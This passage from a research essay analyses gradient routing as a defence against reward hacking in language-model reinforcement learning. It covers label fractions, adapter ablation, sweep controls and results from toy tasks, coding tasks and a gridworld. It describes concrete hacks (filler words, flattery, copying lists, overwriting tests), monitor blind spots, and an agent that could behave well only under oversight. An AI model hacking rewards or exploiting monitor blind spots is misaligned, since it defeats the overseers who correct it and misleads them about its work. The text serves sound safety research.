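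The third column of the table adds absorption by cutting the push on the shared parameters from g to g/10, with the quarantined parameters taking the rest. As the label fraction falls from 50% to 10%, the residual rises only from 5.4% to 6.1%. But absorption this strong can't continue down to a label fraction of zero, where nothing distinguishes the two sets of parameters and the residual should be about 49%.

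Absorption must therefore weaken at some point as the label fraction falls. The last column shows one way this could happen, using the example of the two weights, r and q, which both start at 0.01. A missed hack raises both by the same percentage of their current values, and a flagged hack raises only q, by twice that percentage. Flagged hacks give q a lead that compounds, so the shared parameters learn very little even at a label fraction of 25%. Below that, q's lead is too small to prevent them from learning, and about 70% of the total rise in what they learn comes between 10% and zero. Lower starting values would keep the curve flat down to a lower label fraction.

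A curve can also become steep without any absorption if training continues long after almost every attempt is a hack. With equal pushes and a final hack rate of 99.99% instead of 95%, the residual would be 14% at a label fraction of 80%, 51% at 50% and 83% at 25%. This is unlikely with GRPO, because a group in which every attempt earns the same reward has no above-average attempts to reinforce.

One published result provides a rough check of the equal-push model when no hacks are labelled. In Countdown-Code, Ward and colleagues also trained models in which every episode updated both sets of parameters, and then deleted one set. After the deletion, these models hacked on about 22% of attempts. The equal-push model gives the same figure if they hacked on about 62% of attempts before the deletion. That rate is plausible because models trained without any intervention swapped the test on most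 attempts.

The algebraic model fits the routed runs less well. Those runs ended with less hacking after ablation than before training, and the model cannot produce a rate below the starting one. In real training, practice at solving the puzzles honestly may reduce hacking below that rate.

### Evidence for inoculation

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested inoculation without routing. They trained a LoRA on examples of an unwanted trait, such as flattery or hate speech. They then froze it, attached it to the model, and trained a second LoRA on examples that showed both that trait and a desired one, such as answering in French. Finally, they removed the first LoRA and kept the second.

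Across nine combinations of model and traits, training with the frozen LoRA suppressed the unwanted trait more than ordinary training did. In most of them, the frozen LoRA also lowered the prediction error at the start of the second stage, as one would expect if it left less to learn. A frozen control LoRA with random weights of the same overall size made almost no difference, and one trained on an unrelated trait helped in several cases, but much less. The protection therefore depended mainly on what the frozen parameters had learned.

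The unrelated LoRA reduced the desired trait as well as the unwanted one. Riché and colleagues suggest that the second LoRA may have learned to show both traits only when the first was attached. They also suggest a related reason why the method works, which is that anything the second LoRA learns about the unwanted trait may build on the frozen LoRA and stop working without it. If something similar happens with routing, the ablated model could avoid hacking even if its shared parameters had learned from missed hacks. The log-odds model leaves out this possibility because it treats r and q as independent.

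Ward and colleagues compared routing with a frozen adapter on transcripts of coding agents, with 20% of the hacks labelled. For the frozen adapter, they trained one set of extra neurons on only the labelled hacks, froze it, and then trained the other set on the remaining transcripts, which included all the unlabelled hacks. Routing did better, though the two methods should have worked equally well if inoculation by a fixed set of parameters were the whole explanation.

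The result is suggestive, but it comes from one training run per method and 99 test tasks. With nearly every method, the model hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks under ordinary prompts, so there was little room for hack rates to differ unless the prompt told the model to hack.

The comparison also doesn't prove absorption in the narrow sense. With routing, the quarantined parameters keep learning from missed hacks, whereas the frozen set can't. That continued learning could draw updates away from the shared parameters, which would be absorption. Or it could make hacks still more likely and so shrink later updates, which would be inoculation by parameters that are still learning.

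### Evidence for absorption

The most direct evidence for absorption comes from Shilov and colleagues, who examined the gradients in one of their models trained on English and Spanish stories. They gave the model test stories in each language and computed the updates that training would have made, without blocking any. They compared the small quarantined set of parameters with the much larger shared set by dividing the size of each set's gradient by the size of its parameters.

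By this measure, Spanish stories mainly updated the quarantined parameters, while English stories mainly updated the shared ones. An unlabelled Spanish story would therefore have changed the quarantined parameters proportionally more, even though no label directed its update there. Since both measurements come from the same story, the difference can't be explained by the update being small overall. Comparing the two sets of parameters in this way therefore distinguishes absorption from inoculation better than comparing final scores could.

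The evidence is weaker for the shared parameters, which matter most for the residual. Their updates from English were only slightly larger than those from Spanish. Shilov and colleagues note that this fits poorly with how little Spanish these parameters seemed to learn when 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled. They suggest that the direction of an update may matter as well as its size. An update that improves Spanish predictions can have a very different effect from one of the same size that mostly changes something else.

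The model in this test was also trained with perfect labels, so the measurement shows how unlabelled examples would behave once the quarantined parameters have learned all they can from labelled ones. It can't show whether absorption weakens at a label fraction of 25% or 10%, which determines whether the curve becomes steep.

Ward and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their toy reward-hacking tasks and did not find a strong separation between the two sets. This is weak evidence against absorption, because they mention it only briefly, as an exploratory result without figures. The experiments also differed in ways that could matter. Shilov and colleagues trained whole models from scratch, so the parameters they trained had to learn Spanish. Ward and colleagues added a few neurons to a frozen, already trained model. Many of the toy hacks consisted of adding words such as "actually"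 to an answer, and the frozen model already knew those words, so neither set of new parameters may have needed to learn much.

An experiment by Cloud and colleagues shows what happens when the quarantined parameters don't process unlabelled examples. They trained 28-million-parameter models on children's stories and tried to remove the ability to predict stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They compared routing with other methods, including DEMix, which uses separate blocks of neurons, called experts, for different kinds of text. One expert processed the labelled forest stories, and the other processed all the remaining stories, including unlabelled forest stories.

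When any forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forest expert made the model better at predicting forest stories. The deleted expert had learned only from labelled forest stories, while the remaining expert had learned from all the others, including the unlabelled forest stories. Under the same conditions, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering did. This difference supports Cloud and colleagues' explanation that features learned from labelled examples must also be active on unlabelled ones to prevent the rest of the model from learning the same thing.

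Unlike filtering, however, routing in this experiment also reversed some of the updates to the original neurons, which made them worse at words typical of forest stories. Cloud and colleagues worried that this reversal, rather than the confinement of knowledge, might explain the result. Their preliminary measurements suggested otherwise, because models trained with routing were also worse than filtered models at unrouted words in forest stories. They still describe the learning dynamics of gradient routing as an open question.

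In a later design, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*) built models with a large core and a small quarantined module for each subject that a developer might want to remove. A module is always on when the model trains on labelled text about its subject. The core is also on, but it learns from only a random share of those batches, 30% in an experiment with children's stories. Those batches resemble missed hacks because both the core and the module learn from them, so the design is similar to routing with a label fraction of 70%.

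If the core had learned normally from that 30%, it should have known more about the subject after the module was deleted than a model that had never seen the subject, but it did not. On one removed story topic, the model did about as well as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training, compared with 65% for a model trained on filtered data. Much of that remaining ability is presumably general skill with language. Part of the gap between the two may reflect a slightly weaker core, but there was no sign of extra knowledge. In a larger experiment with scientific papers and code, the core learned from half of the labelled batches, and deleting the module still matched filtering. Restoring the missing knowledge through further training was also about as hard in these models as in filtered ones, which suggests that the core had not kept the knowledge in a hidden form.

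Truly unlabelled text should be a harder test, because the matching module is usually off if training treats the text as core data. In the children's-story experiment, a randomly chosen module was on for half of the core batches. There were four modules, so the matching one would have been on about one time in eight for an unlabelled story, compared with never in DEMix. Roland and colleagues still report that their method removed far more than filtering when labels were incomplete, so having the matching module on occasionally may be enough for absorption or inoculation to work. These results concern knowledge from a fixed collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, missed hacks can multiply, so weak protection early in training could have larger consequences.

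## Running a sweep in which only the label fraction changes

Absorption, inoculation and preempted exploration would each bend the dose-response curve differently, so researchers have to measure its shape. The usual method is a sweep, a series of training runs that differ in only one setting. But changing only the label fraction is difficult because a routed run uses the monitor's flags in several places.

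The only sweep so far on reward hacking used an algorithm that Ward and colleagues call Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT). GRAFT follows a three-stage outline that Cloud and colleagues named expand, route and ablate.

### Two adapters on a frozen model

Each layer of a language model contains a block of neurons called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes every token separately. GRAFT freezes the whole model and adds two much smaller MLPs, called adapters, beside the original one in each layer. The three outputs add together:

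output = MLP(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)

Here x is the input to the MLP, g_R is the adapter that ablation keeps (the shared parameters), and g_F is the adapter it removes (the quarantined parameters). The original model is frozen, so training changes only the two adapters. Any hacking that remains after ablation must therefore come from the original model or the shared adapter.

The adapters are small. For the toy tasks, Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, and gave each adapter 16 neurons per layer. Together the two adapters added about 1.2% to the model's size. In the Countdown-Code experiment, each adapter for Qwen3-8B had 64 neurons per layer, and the two added about 0.7%.

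Each adapter has two weight matrices that read the input and a third that writes the result back into the model. The writing matrix starts at zero, so the adapters have no effect on the model's behavior at first. The reading matrices start with random values, so the two adapters respond to different features of the input from the beginning.

These separate neurons are the reason for choosing MLP adapters over LoRAs, because LoRA corrections to the same matrix merge into one. The more active an MLP adapter's neurons are, the more training changes its writing matrix. If the quarantined neurons already respond to an editable test and the shared neurons don't, training on a missed hack changes the quarantined writing matrix more than the shared one.

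### From an attempt to an update

With both adapters switched on, the model makes 32 attempts per prompt in the toy tasks and 16 in Countdown-Code. The monitor then flags some of the attempts without changing their rewards, and training calculates each attempt's advantage. Once the advantages are fixed, each attempt contributes a separate term to the quantity that training optimises, so the developer can choose which parameters each term updates.

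Suppose a group contains eight attempts at one puzzle. Three are flagged hacks, one is a missed hack and one is an honest success. These five each get a reward of 1, and the other three fail and get 0.

1. The five unflagged attempts earned 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their average reward, the baseline, is 0.4.
2. The standard deviation of all eight rewards is about 0.484.
3. The missed hack has an advantage of (1 − 0.4) / 0.484, or +1.24. The honest success has the same advantage, and each failure has −0.83.
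4. Each flagged hack also has an advantage of +1.24. Its update skips the shared adapter and counts double in the quarantined one.

(Some programs use a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives 0.52 here and an advantage of +1.16.)

The missed hack and the honest success therefore have equally strong effects on the shared adapter. Counting the doubling, the four hacks' combined effect on the quarantined adapter is seven times their effect on the shared one.

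Ordinary GRPO would use the average of all eight rewards, 0.625, as the baseline. The honest success and the missed hack would then each have an advantage of +0.77, and each failure −1.29. The advantages that reach the shared adapter would sum to −2.32, so its updates would mostly make attempts less likely. Ward and colleagues found that a negative average advantage made the ablated model less stable.

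A negative total could also distort the residual. The probabilities of all possible attempts add up to 1, so making the unflagged attempts less likely overall makes the flagged hacks more likely. The shared adapter could then learn to hack from failed attempts that contain no hack. Leaving flagged attempts out of the baseline brings the total to zero, which removes this effect on average.

The correction is imperfect because a group may contain only one unflagged attempt. That attempt is then its own baseline, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. This happens more often when most attempts are hacks and the monitor catches nearly all of them.

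### Keeping the optimiser from cancelling the routing

Doubling keeps the total pressure towards a flagged hack the same as without routing, but only if the two adapters are the same size. Ward and colleagues expect adapters of different sizes to work too, but they haven't tested this.

Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, can cancel both the doubling and the masking (setting the shared adapter's gradient to zero for flagged hacks). It keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. If every gradient doubles, the divisor doubles too, and the step stays the same size.

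Masking has the opposite effect on the gradient, and Adam cancels that too. In an extreme case, suppose that every gradient comes from a hack, the gradients are all alike, and the monitor flags 90% of hacks in each batch. The shared adapter's gradient is then a tenth of its normal size, but Adam's divisor shrinks by the same factor, so Adam still takes a full-sized step towards hacking and the labels would provide no protection. Real batches also contain honest work, which weakens the effect, but a missed hack could still have more influence at a high label fraction than at a low one.

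Ward and colleagues correct for this with a modified optimiser called split-moment AdamW ("moments" are the two running averages). This kind of correction works if the divisor is based on the gradients before masking and doubling, because masking then shrinks the steps and doubling enlarges them, as intended.

### Anchor updates and ablation

In Countdown-Code, each batch contained 1,024 ordinary attempts and 64 anchor attempts, made with the quarantined adapter switched off. The anchor tasks were LeetCode programming problems. The toy tasks had 512 ordinary and 128 anchor attempts per batch. Shilov and colleagues similarly switched off the quarantined parameters for a quarter of the English stories.

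Anchor updates matter much more in some tasks than in others. When Ward and colleagues left them out, the ablated model's performance on honest work fell almost to zero in two of the six toy tasks and below the starting model's in one other. In Countdown-Code, leaving them out made no significant difference to either honest performance or hacking, though Ward and colleagues suspect it would in longer runs.

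Hacks in anchor attempts are especially harmful, because the shared adapter has to learn from them alone. Ideally the anchor tasks would offer no way to hack, but Ward and colleagues found it hard to design suitable ones for their toy tasks, so they reused the toy tasks as anchors and subtracted 2 points of reward whenever the monitor flagged an anchor attempt. In their experiment with fixed transcripts, where hacks can't become more frequent, they drew the anchors at random from the unlabelled data, even though about 44% of those transcripts contained hacks.

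At the end of the run, the developer sets the quarantined adapter's writing matrices to zero. Ablation takes no further training, so an experimenter can also ablate earlier checkpoints to see how the residual developed.

### Two ways to lower the label fraction

The simplest way to lower the label fraction is to drop flags at random, as Ward and colleagues did in their sweep. Shilov and colleagues did the equivalent with text by moving a growing share of the Spanish stories from the labelled pool to the unlabelled one, keeping the total amount of text constant.

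Dropping flags simulates a weak monitor without changing the false positive rate. Another common method, used by Wong, Engels and Nanda in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, starts with true labels and flips some at random, which adds false positives. Suppose a batch contains 100 hacks and 100 honest attempts. Dropping 30% of the flags leaves 70 flagged hacks and no false positives. Flipping 30% of the labels also leaves 70 flagged hacks, but it flags 30 honest attempts too. With routing, those 30 would train only the quarantined adapter, and ablation would delete what the model learned from them.

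In a toy task, an experimenter could apply the random draw to all hacks instead of only those a particular monitor detects. The realised label fraction would then stay close to the chosen one throughout training, even if the model changed its mix of hacks. This isn't true of Ward and colleagues' sweep, because their monitors never flag hacks in the blind spot.

Random misses probably harm routing less than a real monitor's errors would. Wong and colleagues found a similar difference when they penalized hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors and 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. Part of the reason is that penalties reward the model for evading a real monitor. Routing doesn't reward evasion, so we don't know how large the difference would be for routing.

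The other way to lower the label fraction is to hide whole kinds of hack from the monitor. In the toy addition task, the model earns extra reward for putting "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" in its answers, and the monitor flags only answers containing "indeed". An experimenter could remove words from the monitor's list one at a time. Hiding whole kinds of hack is closer to a real blind spot, but it changes which hacks the monitor misses as well as how many.

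Ward and colleagues reversed the addition monitor, so that it missed answers that hacked only with the word "indeed" and caught the hacks it had previously missed. The model trained with routing then hacked about 60% of the time. The reversal lowered the starting label fraction from 81% to about 19%, but it also changed which trick was hidden, so the result doesn't show which change was responsible. Keeping the original monitor and dropping flags at random until the starting label fraction is 19% would help separate the two. The 25% recall setting in their sweep comes close, with a starting fraction of about 20%.

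A full curve for blind spots would require several runs at each label fraction, with a different set of hacks hidden in each run. If the residual varied greatly between runs at the same fraction, the fraction would be a poor predictor of what survives ablation.

The flagged hacks shouldn't differ from the missed ones in some irrelevant way. This happened in the blog post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, where the injected hacks came from another source, which made routing too easy.

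### Controls

A sweep needs several comparison runs. Two of them are the ends of the curve, and the others help to explain its height.

| Run | How it is trained | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No training | Hacking already present |
| Loophole closed | Same tasks, but hacks earn nothing | Effect of honest practice on hacking |
| No intervention | Every episode updates both adapters, and both stay | How much hacking the task teaches |
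| Ablation without routing | Every episode updates both adapters, and one is deleted | Residual at a label fraction of 0% |
| Perfect labels | Routing with every hack flagged | Residual at a label fraction of 100% |
| Filtering | Flagged episodes are dropped, at the same recall | Residual when missed hacks have their full effect |

The run with no intervention shows whether there was any hacking for routing to prevent. Wong and colleagues trained models on LeetCode problems where the model could overwrite the tests. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in all of their runs on hard problems, but in only 60% of runs on easier ones. A low residual on the easier problems could therefore be due to luck rather than routing.

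This control should also use the same settings as the routed runs. In Countdown-Code, Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for different methods. The runs with no intervention had a learning rate three times that of the routed runs, while the runs with ablation but no routing had the same rate as the routed runs. Separate tuning is fair for comparing each method at its best, but a sweep should keep the learning rate fixed so that it doesn't affect the shape of the curve.

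A control run with ablation but no routing is important because deleting half of what a model learned will usually reduce hacking, regardless of what the monitor labelled. An experimenter who compares routed models only with the untreated model would attribute that reduction to the labels. If the routed runs include anchor updates, the control needs them too.

Runs with perfect labels show the lowest residual hack rate the sweep can reach. The runs at 100% recall in Ward and colleagues' sweep don't show this, because the monitors had blind spots. If the residual rate with perfect labels is above the starting model's hack rate, missed hacks can't explain the excess, and the experimenter should check whether it comes from the anchor updates or from habits learned from honest work. If it is below the starting rate, the run with the loophole closed can show whether honest practice is enough to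 explain the drop, as it may be in Countdown-Code.

Comparing routing with filtering at the same recall measures how much better routing is than discarding the flagged episodes, but filtering also leaves less data to learn from. In their Spanish experiments, Shilov and colleagues trained the filtered models for one pass through the remaining text, so they had less training than the routed models. In later experiments on removing biology from models trained on Wikipedia, they gave every model the same number of training steps.

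Losing data is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning. Wong and colleagues point out that filtering removes attempts from each group, which effectively shrinks the batch. If a monitor flags 12 of 16 attempts, only four are left to compare. A model filtered at a high label fraction may then hack less only because it has learned less overall. One remedy is to keep generating attempts until every run has the same number of unflagged ones.

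If the monitor has a blind spot, the realised label fractions under filtering and routing also diverge, even with the same monitor, because only filtering shifts the model towards the hacks that the monitor misses. Comparing the two methods at the same recall shows a developer which to choose with a given monitor, but not how they would compare if the monitor missed the same share of hacks in both.

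### What else changes with the label fraction

Even with these controls, lowering the label fraction changes the strength of each update, because the baseline depends on which attempts the monitor flags. The table below uses the same eight attempts (four hacks, one honest success and three failures) and varies only how many hacks the monitor catches.

| Label fraction | Baseline | Advantage of each unflagged success | Total advantage of missed hacks |
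|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 1.55 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.40 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.03 | 2.07 |
| 25% | 0.57 | 0.89 | 2.66 |
| 0% | 0.63 | 0.77 | 3.10 |

As the label fraction falls from 75% to 0%, the number of missed hacks quadruples, but their total push on the shared adapter grows only 2.5 times. This alone would make the curve level off as more hacks go unlabelled. The honest success's advantage also falls by half between the top and bottom rows. A model trained at a low label fraction may therefore be worse at the honest task, which is one more reason to report its success rate beside the residual.

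#### Anchor penalties

A more serious complication in the toy sweep is that its anchor updates penalise flagged attempts, so lowering the monitor's recall apparently weakens that penalty too. A detectable hack in an anchor attempt loses 2 points if the monitor flags it, so its average loss is 2 points at 100% recall, 1 at 50%, 0.5 at 25% and 0.2 at 10%.

These losses have to outweigh what the hack earns. In the addition task and the questions about cities and objects, a hack can earn up to 0.3 points. If it earns the full amount, the break-even recall is 15%, so the penalty outweighs the gain at 25% recall but not at 10%. In the persona task, flattery can earn up to 0.9 points, which raises the break-even recall to 45%. The break-even recall is harder to work out for the other two tasks because a model that repeats a phrase or copies an unsorted list also loses some of its honest reward.

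Below the break-even point, anchor updates would on average reward the hacks they were supposed to discourage, with the quarantined adapter switched off. The residual could then rise sharply between 25% and 10% recall in three tasks, and between 50% and 25% in the persona task, even if routing itself had no threshold. An experimenter can avoid this by using the full monitor for anchor updates at every setting, or by using anchor tasks with no loophole. Ward and colleagues tried the second option at full recall, using only the toy prompts on which hacking earns nothing. The ablated models never hacked, even with 16 ordinary attempts for every anchor attempt, though the anchors may have caused some of their improvement on the honest task.

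#### The number of labelled hacks

Lowering the label fraction also reduces the number of labelled hacks that reach the quarantined adapter, and that number may matter too. A toy run of 1,000 steps contains 512,000 ordinary attempts. If a fifth of them were detectable hacks, a monitor with 10% recall would still flag about 10,000. At the same recall, a coding run with only 200 hacks would have 20 labelled examples, which might be too few for the quarantined adapter to learn the behaviour. A curve that is flat down to 10% in a toy task may therefore become steep at a much higher label fraction in a task where hacks are rare or each attempt takes a lot of compute.

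Changing the share of prompts that allow a hack while keeping the recall fixed separates the number of labelled hacks from the label fraction, because the number changes but the fraction stays roughly the same.

#### The length of the run

Hacking may start earlier at some label fractions than at others, so runs of the same length can contain very different amounts of it. Wong and colleagues found that hacking appeared about 70 steps later on average with easier problems than with hard ones. They trained for 400 steps, long enough for the behaviour to settle, and extending the runs on easier problems to 800 steps made little difference.

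With routing, the residual can keep falling after the reward has levelled off, so a developer who stopped training at that point would overstate the residual. Ward and colleagues saw this later fall in some of their toy tasks and trained for 500 to 2,000 steps, until every method had settled. If the fall is slower at low label fractions, stopping early would also make the curve look steeper than it is. Continued anchor updates are one possible cause of the fall, and if they are responsible, a weaker anchor penalty could slow it.

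#### Repeated runs

Runs with identical settings can end very differently. Ward and colleagues repeated each toy run three times with different random seeds, and Wong and colleagues repeated each of theirs ten times. If three runs have an average residual of 30%, all three models could hack on about 30% of attempts, or one could hack on 90% and the others never. In the second case, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of deploying the model that hacks on 90% of attempts.

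Three runs can also miss such failures. If one run in five ends with a high residual, about half of all three-run sets will contain no such run, compared with about 11% of ten-run sets. A sharp rise between two neighbouring label fractions could then be due to one unlucky run, so a sweep should plot every run as well as the average.

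## Residual hacking in small reinforcement learning tasks

Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M on six toy tasks at four levels of monitor recall, with three runs per setting. A program can recognise every hack in these tasks, but the tasks differ greatly from real training. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) summarise the same work in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* and describe the experiments as limited to small models and simple monitors.

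### Six tasks with a bonus for hacking

In each task, the model earns reward for an honest skill, and on some prompts it can also earn a bonus by hacking. On the remaining prompts, only the honest skill earns reward, so the model can still learn that skill there.

| Task | Prompts where hacking pays | Hack | Largest bonus | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | Sum is above 1,000 | Adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" | 0.3 | Hacks without "indeed" |
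| Questions about cities | City is in the Americas | Same four words | 0.3 | Hacks without "indeed" |
| Questions about objects | Question is about colour | Same four words | 0.3 | Hacks that use only "indeed" |
| Questions put by a persona | Question is open-ended | Flattery, such as "lovely" or "thrilled" | 0.9 | Flattery without "beautiful" |
| Repeating a phrase | Prompt asks for the phrase "exactly one time" | Repeating it more than once | 1.0 | Repeats with other words in between |
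| Sorting a list | Prompt gives no output format | Copying the list unsorted | About 0.7–1.0 | Copies with commas or other tokens in between |

In the object task, the model might have to name the colour of a jacket. It earns 1 point if its answer starts with the expected word, plus 0.1 for each different filler word, up to 0.3. If the expected word is "black", then "Black, actually, quite exactly" earns 1.3 points, and the monitor flags it. "Black, indeed" earns 1.1 and is not flagged. Before training, four-fifths of the model's hacks went unflagged like this. Hacking doesn't stop the model from doing the task, because it can name the right colour and then add filler words.

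In the sorting task it does interfere. The model receives a list of 4 to 11 numbers and earns the fraction of positions it gets right. The bonus for copying is the fraction of positions where the output matches the original list, minus the fraction that a correctly sorted list would match. For example, the list 9 2 5 1 8 should become 1 2 5 8 9. The 2 and the 5 are already in the right place, so an exact copy earns 0.4 for sorting and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for copying. If the two rewards are added, the total is 1, the same as for a perfect sort. This is true of any list, and copying is much easier to learn. Ward and colleagues identify this task as having the strongest bias towards hacking.

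Ward and colleagues also tried a harder version of the task. In the ordinary version, prompts where copying doesn't raise the reward include an instruction to reply with only the sorted list. In the harder version, these prompts lacked the instruction and differed only in putting the largest number first. The model didn't learn the difference and copied lists on every kind of prompt, so training had no sorted lists to reinforce, and routing could not fix this. Reward penalties did slightly better because they reduced the reward for copying. Flagging a larger fraction of hacks would not have solved the problem, since routing doesn't change the reward.

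Ward and colleagues adjusted the hacks and blind spots until training without any intervention ended with a high rate of detectable hacks, and until a reward penalty failed to stop the undetectable ones. The first condition probably helps routing, because frequent detectable hacks give the quarantined parameters plenty of labelled examples, although the adjustments were not made to make routing look good.

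### Hacking after ablation at each recall

At full recall, routing reduced hacking after ablation to roughly zero, and the ablated models were still better at the honest tasks than the starting model. Models trained without routing kept both detectable and undetectable hacks after one adapter was deleted.

In the recall sweep, the monitor flagged each detectable hack with a probability of 100%, 50%, 25% or 10%. Ward and colleagues present the results in graphs, without a table of rates, and measure hacking only on prompts where hacking is rewarded. They report that routing left less hacking than a reward penalty at every recall level, and that it often reduced hacking substantially even at 10%. However, routing also often left the model worse at the honest task than the penalty did.

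#### Comparison with a penalty

The advantage over penalties at low recall is less impressive than it sounds, because the sweep used a penalty of only 2 points for every task. In their main comparison, Ward and colleagues chose the penalty separately for each task, settling on 5 points for addition and 10 for sorting, objects and personas. At 10% recall, a 2-point penalty reduces the reward for a detectable hack by only 0.2 points on average. This is less than the full bonus in the addition, city, object and persona tasks, so a model that hacks openly still comes out ahead. A 10-point penalty would have reduced its reward by 1 point on average, more than the bonus in any of those four tasks.

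The results at 50% recall are a fairer test. The average loss there is 1 point, so a detectable hack brings no net gain in those four tasks, and the penalty's main remaining weakness is the blind spot. Routing still left less hacking than the penalty did.

#### Comparison with no intervention

The result at 10% recall is more interesting for the dose-response curve. Whatever mix of hacks the model uses, a monitor that flags a tenth of the detectable hacks can't flag much more than a tenth of all hacks. A substantial reduction in hacking at this setting therefore means routing worked with at least nine in ten hacks unlabelled.

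It is harder to tell how much of the reduction came from the labels, because the sweep's other reference point, a model trained with no intervention, keeps both adapters. In the log-odds model, deleting an adapter can roughly halve the hack rate even when the monitor flags nothing, so a substantial drop at 10% recall may not be due to routing.

Ablation without routing is the control that would settle this, but Ward and colleagues included it in their main comparison and not in the sweep. Since the models ablated without routing kept both kinds of hack, residual hacking has to rise somewhere between full recall and no labels. The sweep's summary doesn't show where, but its use of "often" suggests that routing had already stopped working well in some tasks at 10% recall. The weaker penalty on anchor attempts may be part of the reason.

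Other parts of the training could reduce residual hacking without any labels. In the toy tasks, Ward and colleagues added a KL penalty, which penalises the model for giving words very different probabilities from the starting model's. The penalty also applies to anchor attempts, where the quarantined adapter is off, so each anchor update pulls the future ablated model back towards the starting model. The starting model hacked on between 0.3% and 14.7% of attempts, depending on the task. This pull is the same at every recall, so it would tend to flatten the curve of residual hacking against recall. The coefficient was small, at 0.05, and nobody has measured the effect. The Countdown-Code experiment had no KL penalty.

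Training on prompts without a loophole is not enough by itself to stop hacking. In a separate experiment, Ward and colleagues trained models with a reward penalty and drew up to half of the training attempts from prompts where hacking earns nothing. The models still hacked in five of the six tasks.

The error bars on the graphs show one standard error on each side of the average of three runs. If results are normally distributed across runs, such a bar has only about a 58% chance of containing the true average, and a 95% interval would be more than four times as wide. A small rise or dip between two neighbouring recall settings could therefore easily be noise.

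#### The cost to honest work

Ward and colleagues suggest two reasons why routing often did worse than penalties on the honest task. Some of the honest skill may have ended up in the adapter that ablation deletes. Also, in some settings, such as the harder sorting task, the model hacks so consistently while both adapters are on that it rarely attempts the honest task.

The sweep's graphs plot honest performance against hacking, and a developer would want settings with high honest performance and little hacking. Ward and colleagues say that no other method beat routing on both measures at once in their main comparison. They make no such general claim for the settings with lower recall.

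### From recall to label fraction

The blind spots differ in size between tasks, so the same recall setting corresponds to a different starting label fraction in each task. The last column gives the estimated number of hacks the monitor would flag at 10% recall in the first batch of 512 ordinary attempts, assuming the starting hack rates apply to the whole batch.

| Toy task | Label fraction at 100% recall | At 25% recall | At 10% recall | Flagged hacks per batch at 10% recall |
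|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 81% | 20% | 8% | 6 |
| Questions about cities | 59% | 15% | 6% | 1 |
| Questions put by a persona | 33% | 8% | 3% | 0.5 |
| Repeating a phrase | 33% | 8% | 3% | 0.05 |
| Sorting a list | 30% | 7% | 3% | 0.7 |
| Questions about objects | 20% | 5% | 2% | 0.8 |

Labels are very scarce at first. In the phrase task, at 10% recall, the monitor would flag about one hack every 20 batches. Until the hack became more common, almost all hacks would go unflagged and update both adapters, so the quarantined adapter would gain hardly any lead over the shared one. In the versions of the log-odds model that include absorption or inoculation, these early misses do more damage than later ones.

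What the recall sweep measures also depends on the task. At 10% recall in the addition task, about four-fifths of the missed hacks are initially hacks the monitor could have caught, so the sweep mostly measures the effect of random misses. In the object task, about four-fifths of the missed hacks are in the blind spot, and raising recall from 10% to 100% only raises the starting label fraction from 2% to 20%.

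#### How the mix can change

These fractions are only starting values, and the bonus rules give some idea of how they might change. Ward and colleagues report that before ablation the models never learned which hacks the monitor could detect, so the mix of hacks should depend mainly on which ones give the most reward and which the model finds first.

In the object task, every hack that gets the full 0.3-point bonus is detectable. The full bonus requires three different filler words, and any three of the four include at least two that the monitor looks for. An answer that uses only "indeed" gets 0.1 points. If training pushes the model towards the full bonus, the detectable share should rise from 20% towards 100%, and the label fraction at 10% recall should rise from 2% towards 10%.

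The addition task offers no such guarantee, because a model can earn the full bonus inside the blind spot by using "actually", "exactly" and "quite" without "indeed". Its label fraction could rise from 81% or fall well below it, depending on which words the model settles on. By the end of training, the object task could have the higher label fraction, even though it started with a much lower one.

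Plotting the residual against the starting fractions could therefore put the tasks in the wrong order. The realised label fraction is a better measure, and Ward and colleagues recorded the data needed to calculate it. Their training graphs show the rates of detectable and undetectable hacks separately at every recall. For example, if a model made 60 detectable and 20 undetectable hacks per 100 attempts, a recall of 25% would mean a label fraction of 0.25 × 60/80, or about 19%. The calculation should use the rates with both adapters on, since those attempts produce the ordinary updates. The code is public and the model is small, so repeating the sweep with these counts, more seeds and the missing control should take fairly little work or compute.

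Until someone does that, the sweep supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that routing may still be useful when a monitor catches some examples of a common hack and randomly misses most of the others. It provides much less evidence about blind spots, and reversing the one in the addition task left the model hacking on about 60% of attempts.

### An earlier curve from a gridworld

In 2024, Cloud and colleagues had already varied the amount of labelling in reinforcement learning, using a network with about 273,000 parameters. The network controlled an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with two target squares, called Diamond and Ghost. The agent had 32 moves to reach one of them, and the aim was a policy that goes to Diamond and avoids Ghost.

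At the start of each episode, each target had a fixed probability, called the oversight level, of being under oversight. If the agent reached a target under oversight, the training algorithm received a label identifying that target. If the agent reached any other target, the label indicated only that it had reached one. The agent could see which targets were under oversight, so it could in principle behave well only when it was being watched.

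The network had two groups of neurons, a Diamond expert and a Ghost expert, and a gate that mixed their outputs. Reaching either target earned the same reward. Labelled episodes trained only the expert for the target reached, and trained the gate to favour that expert. Unlabelled episodes trained the whole network as usual. For testing, Cloud and colleagues set the gate to use the Diamond expert.

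This agent already behaved usefully and outperformed the other methods with 1% oversight. With 5%, it performed about as well as they did with six times as much oversight.

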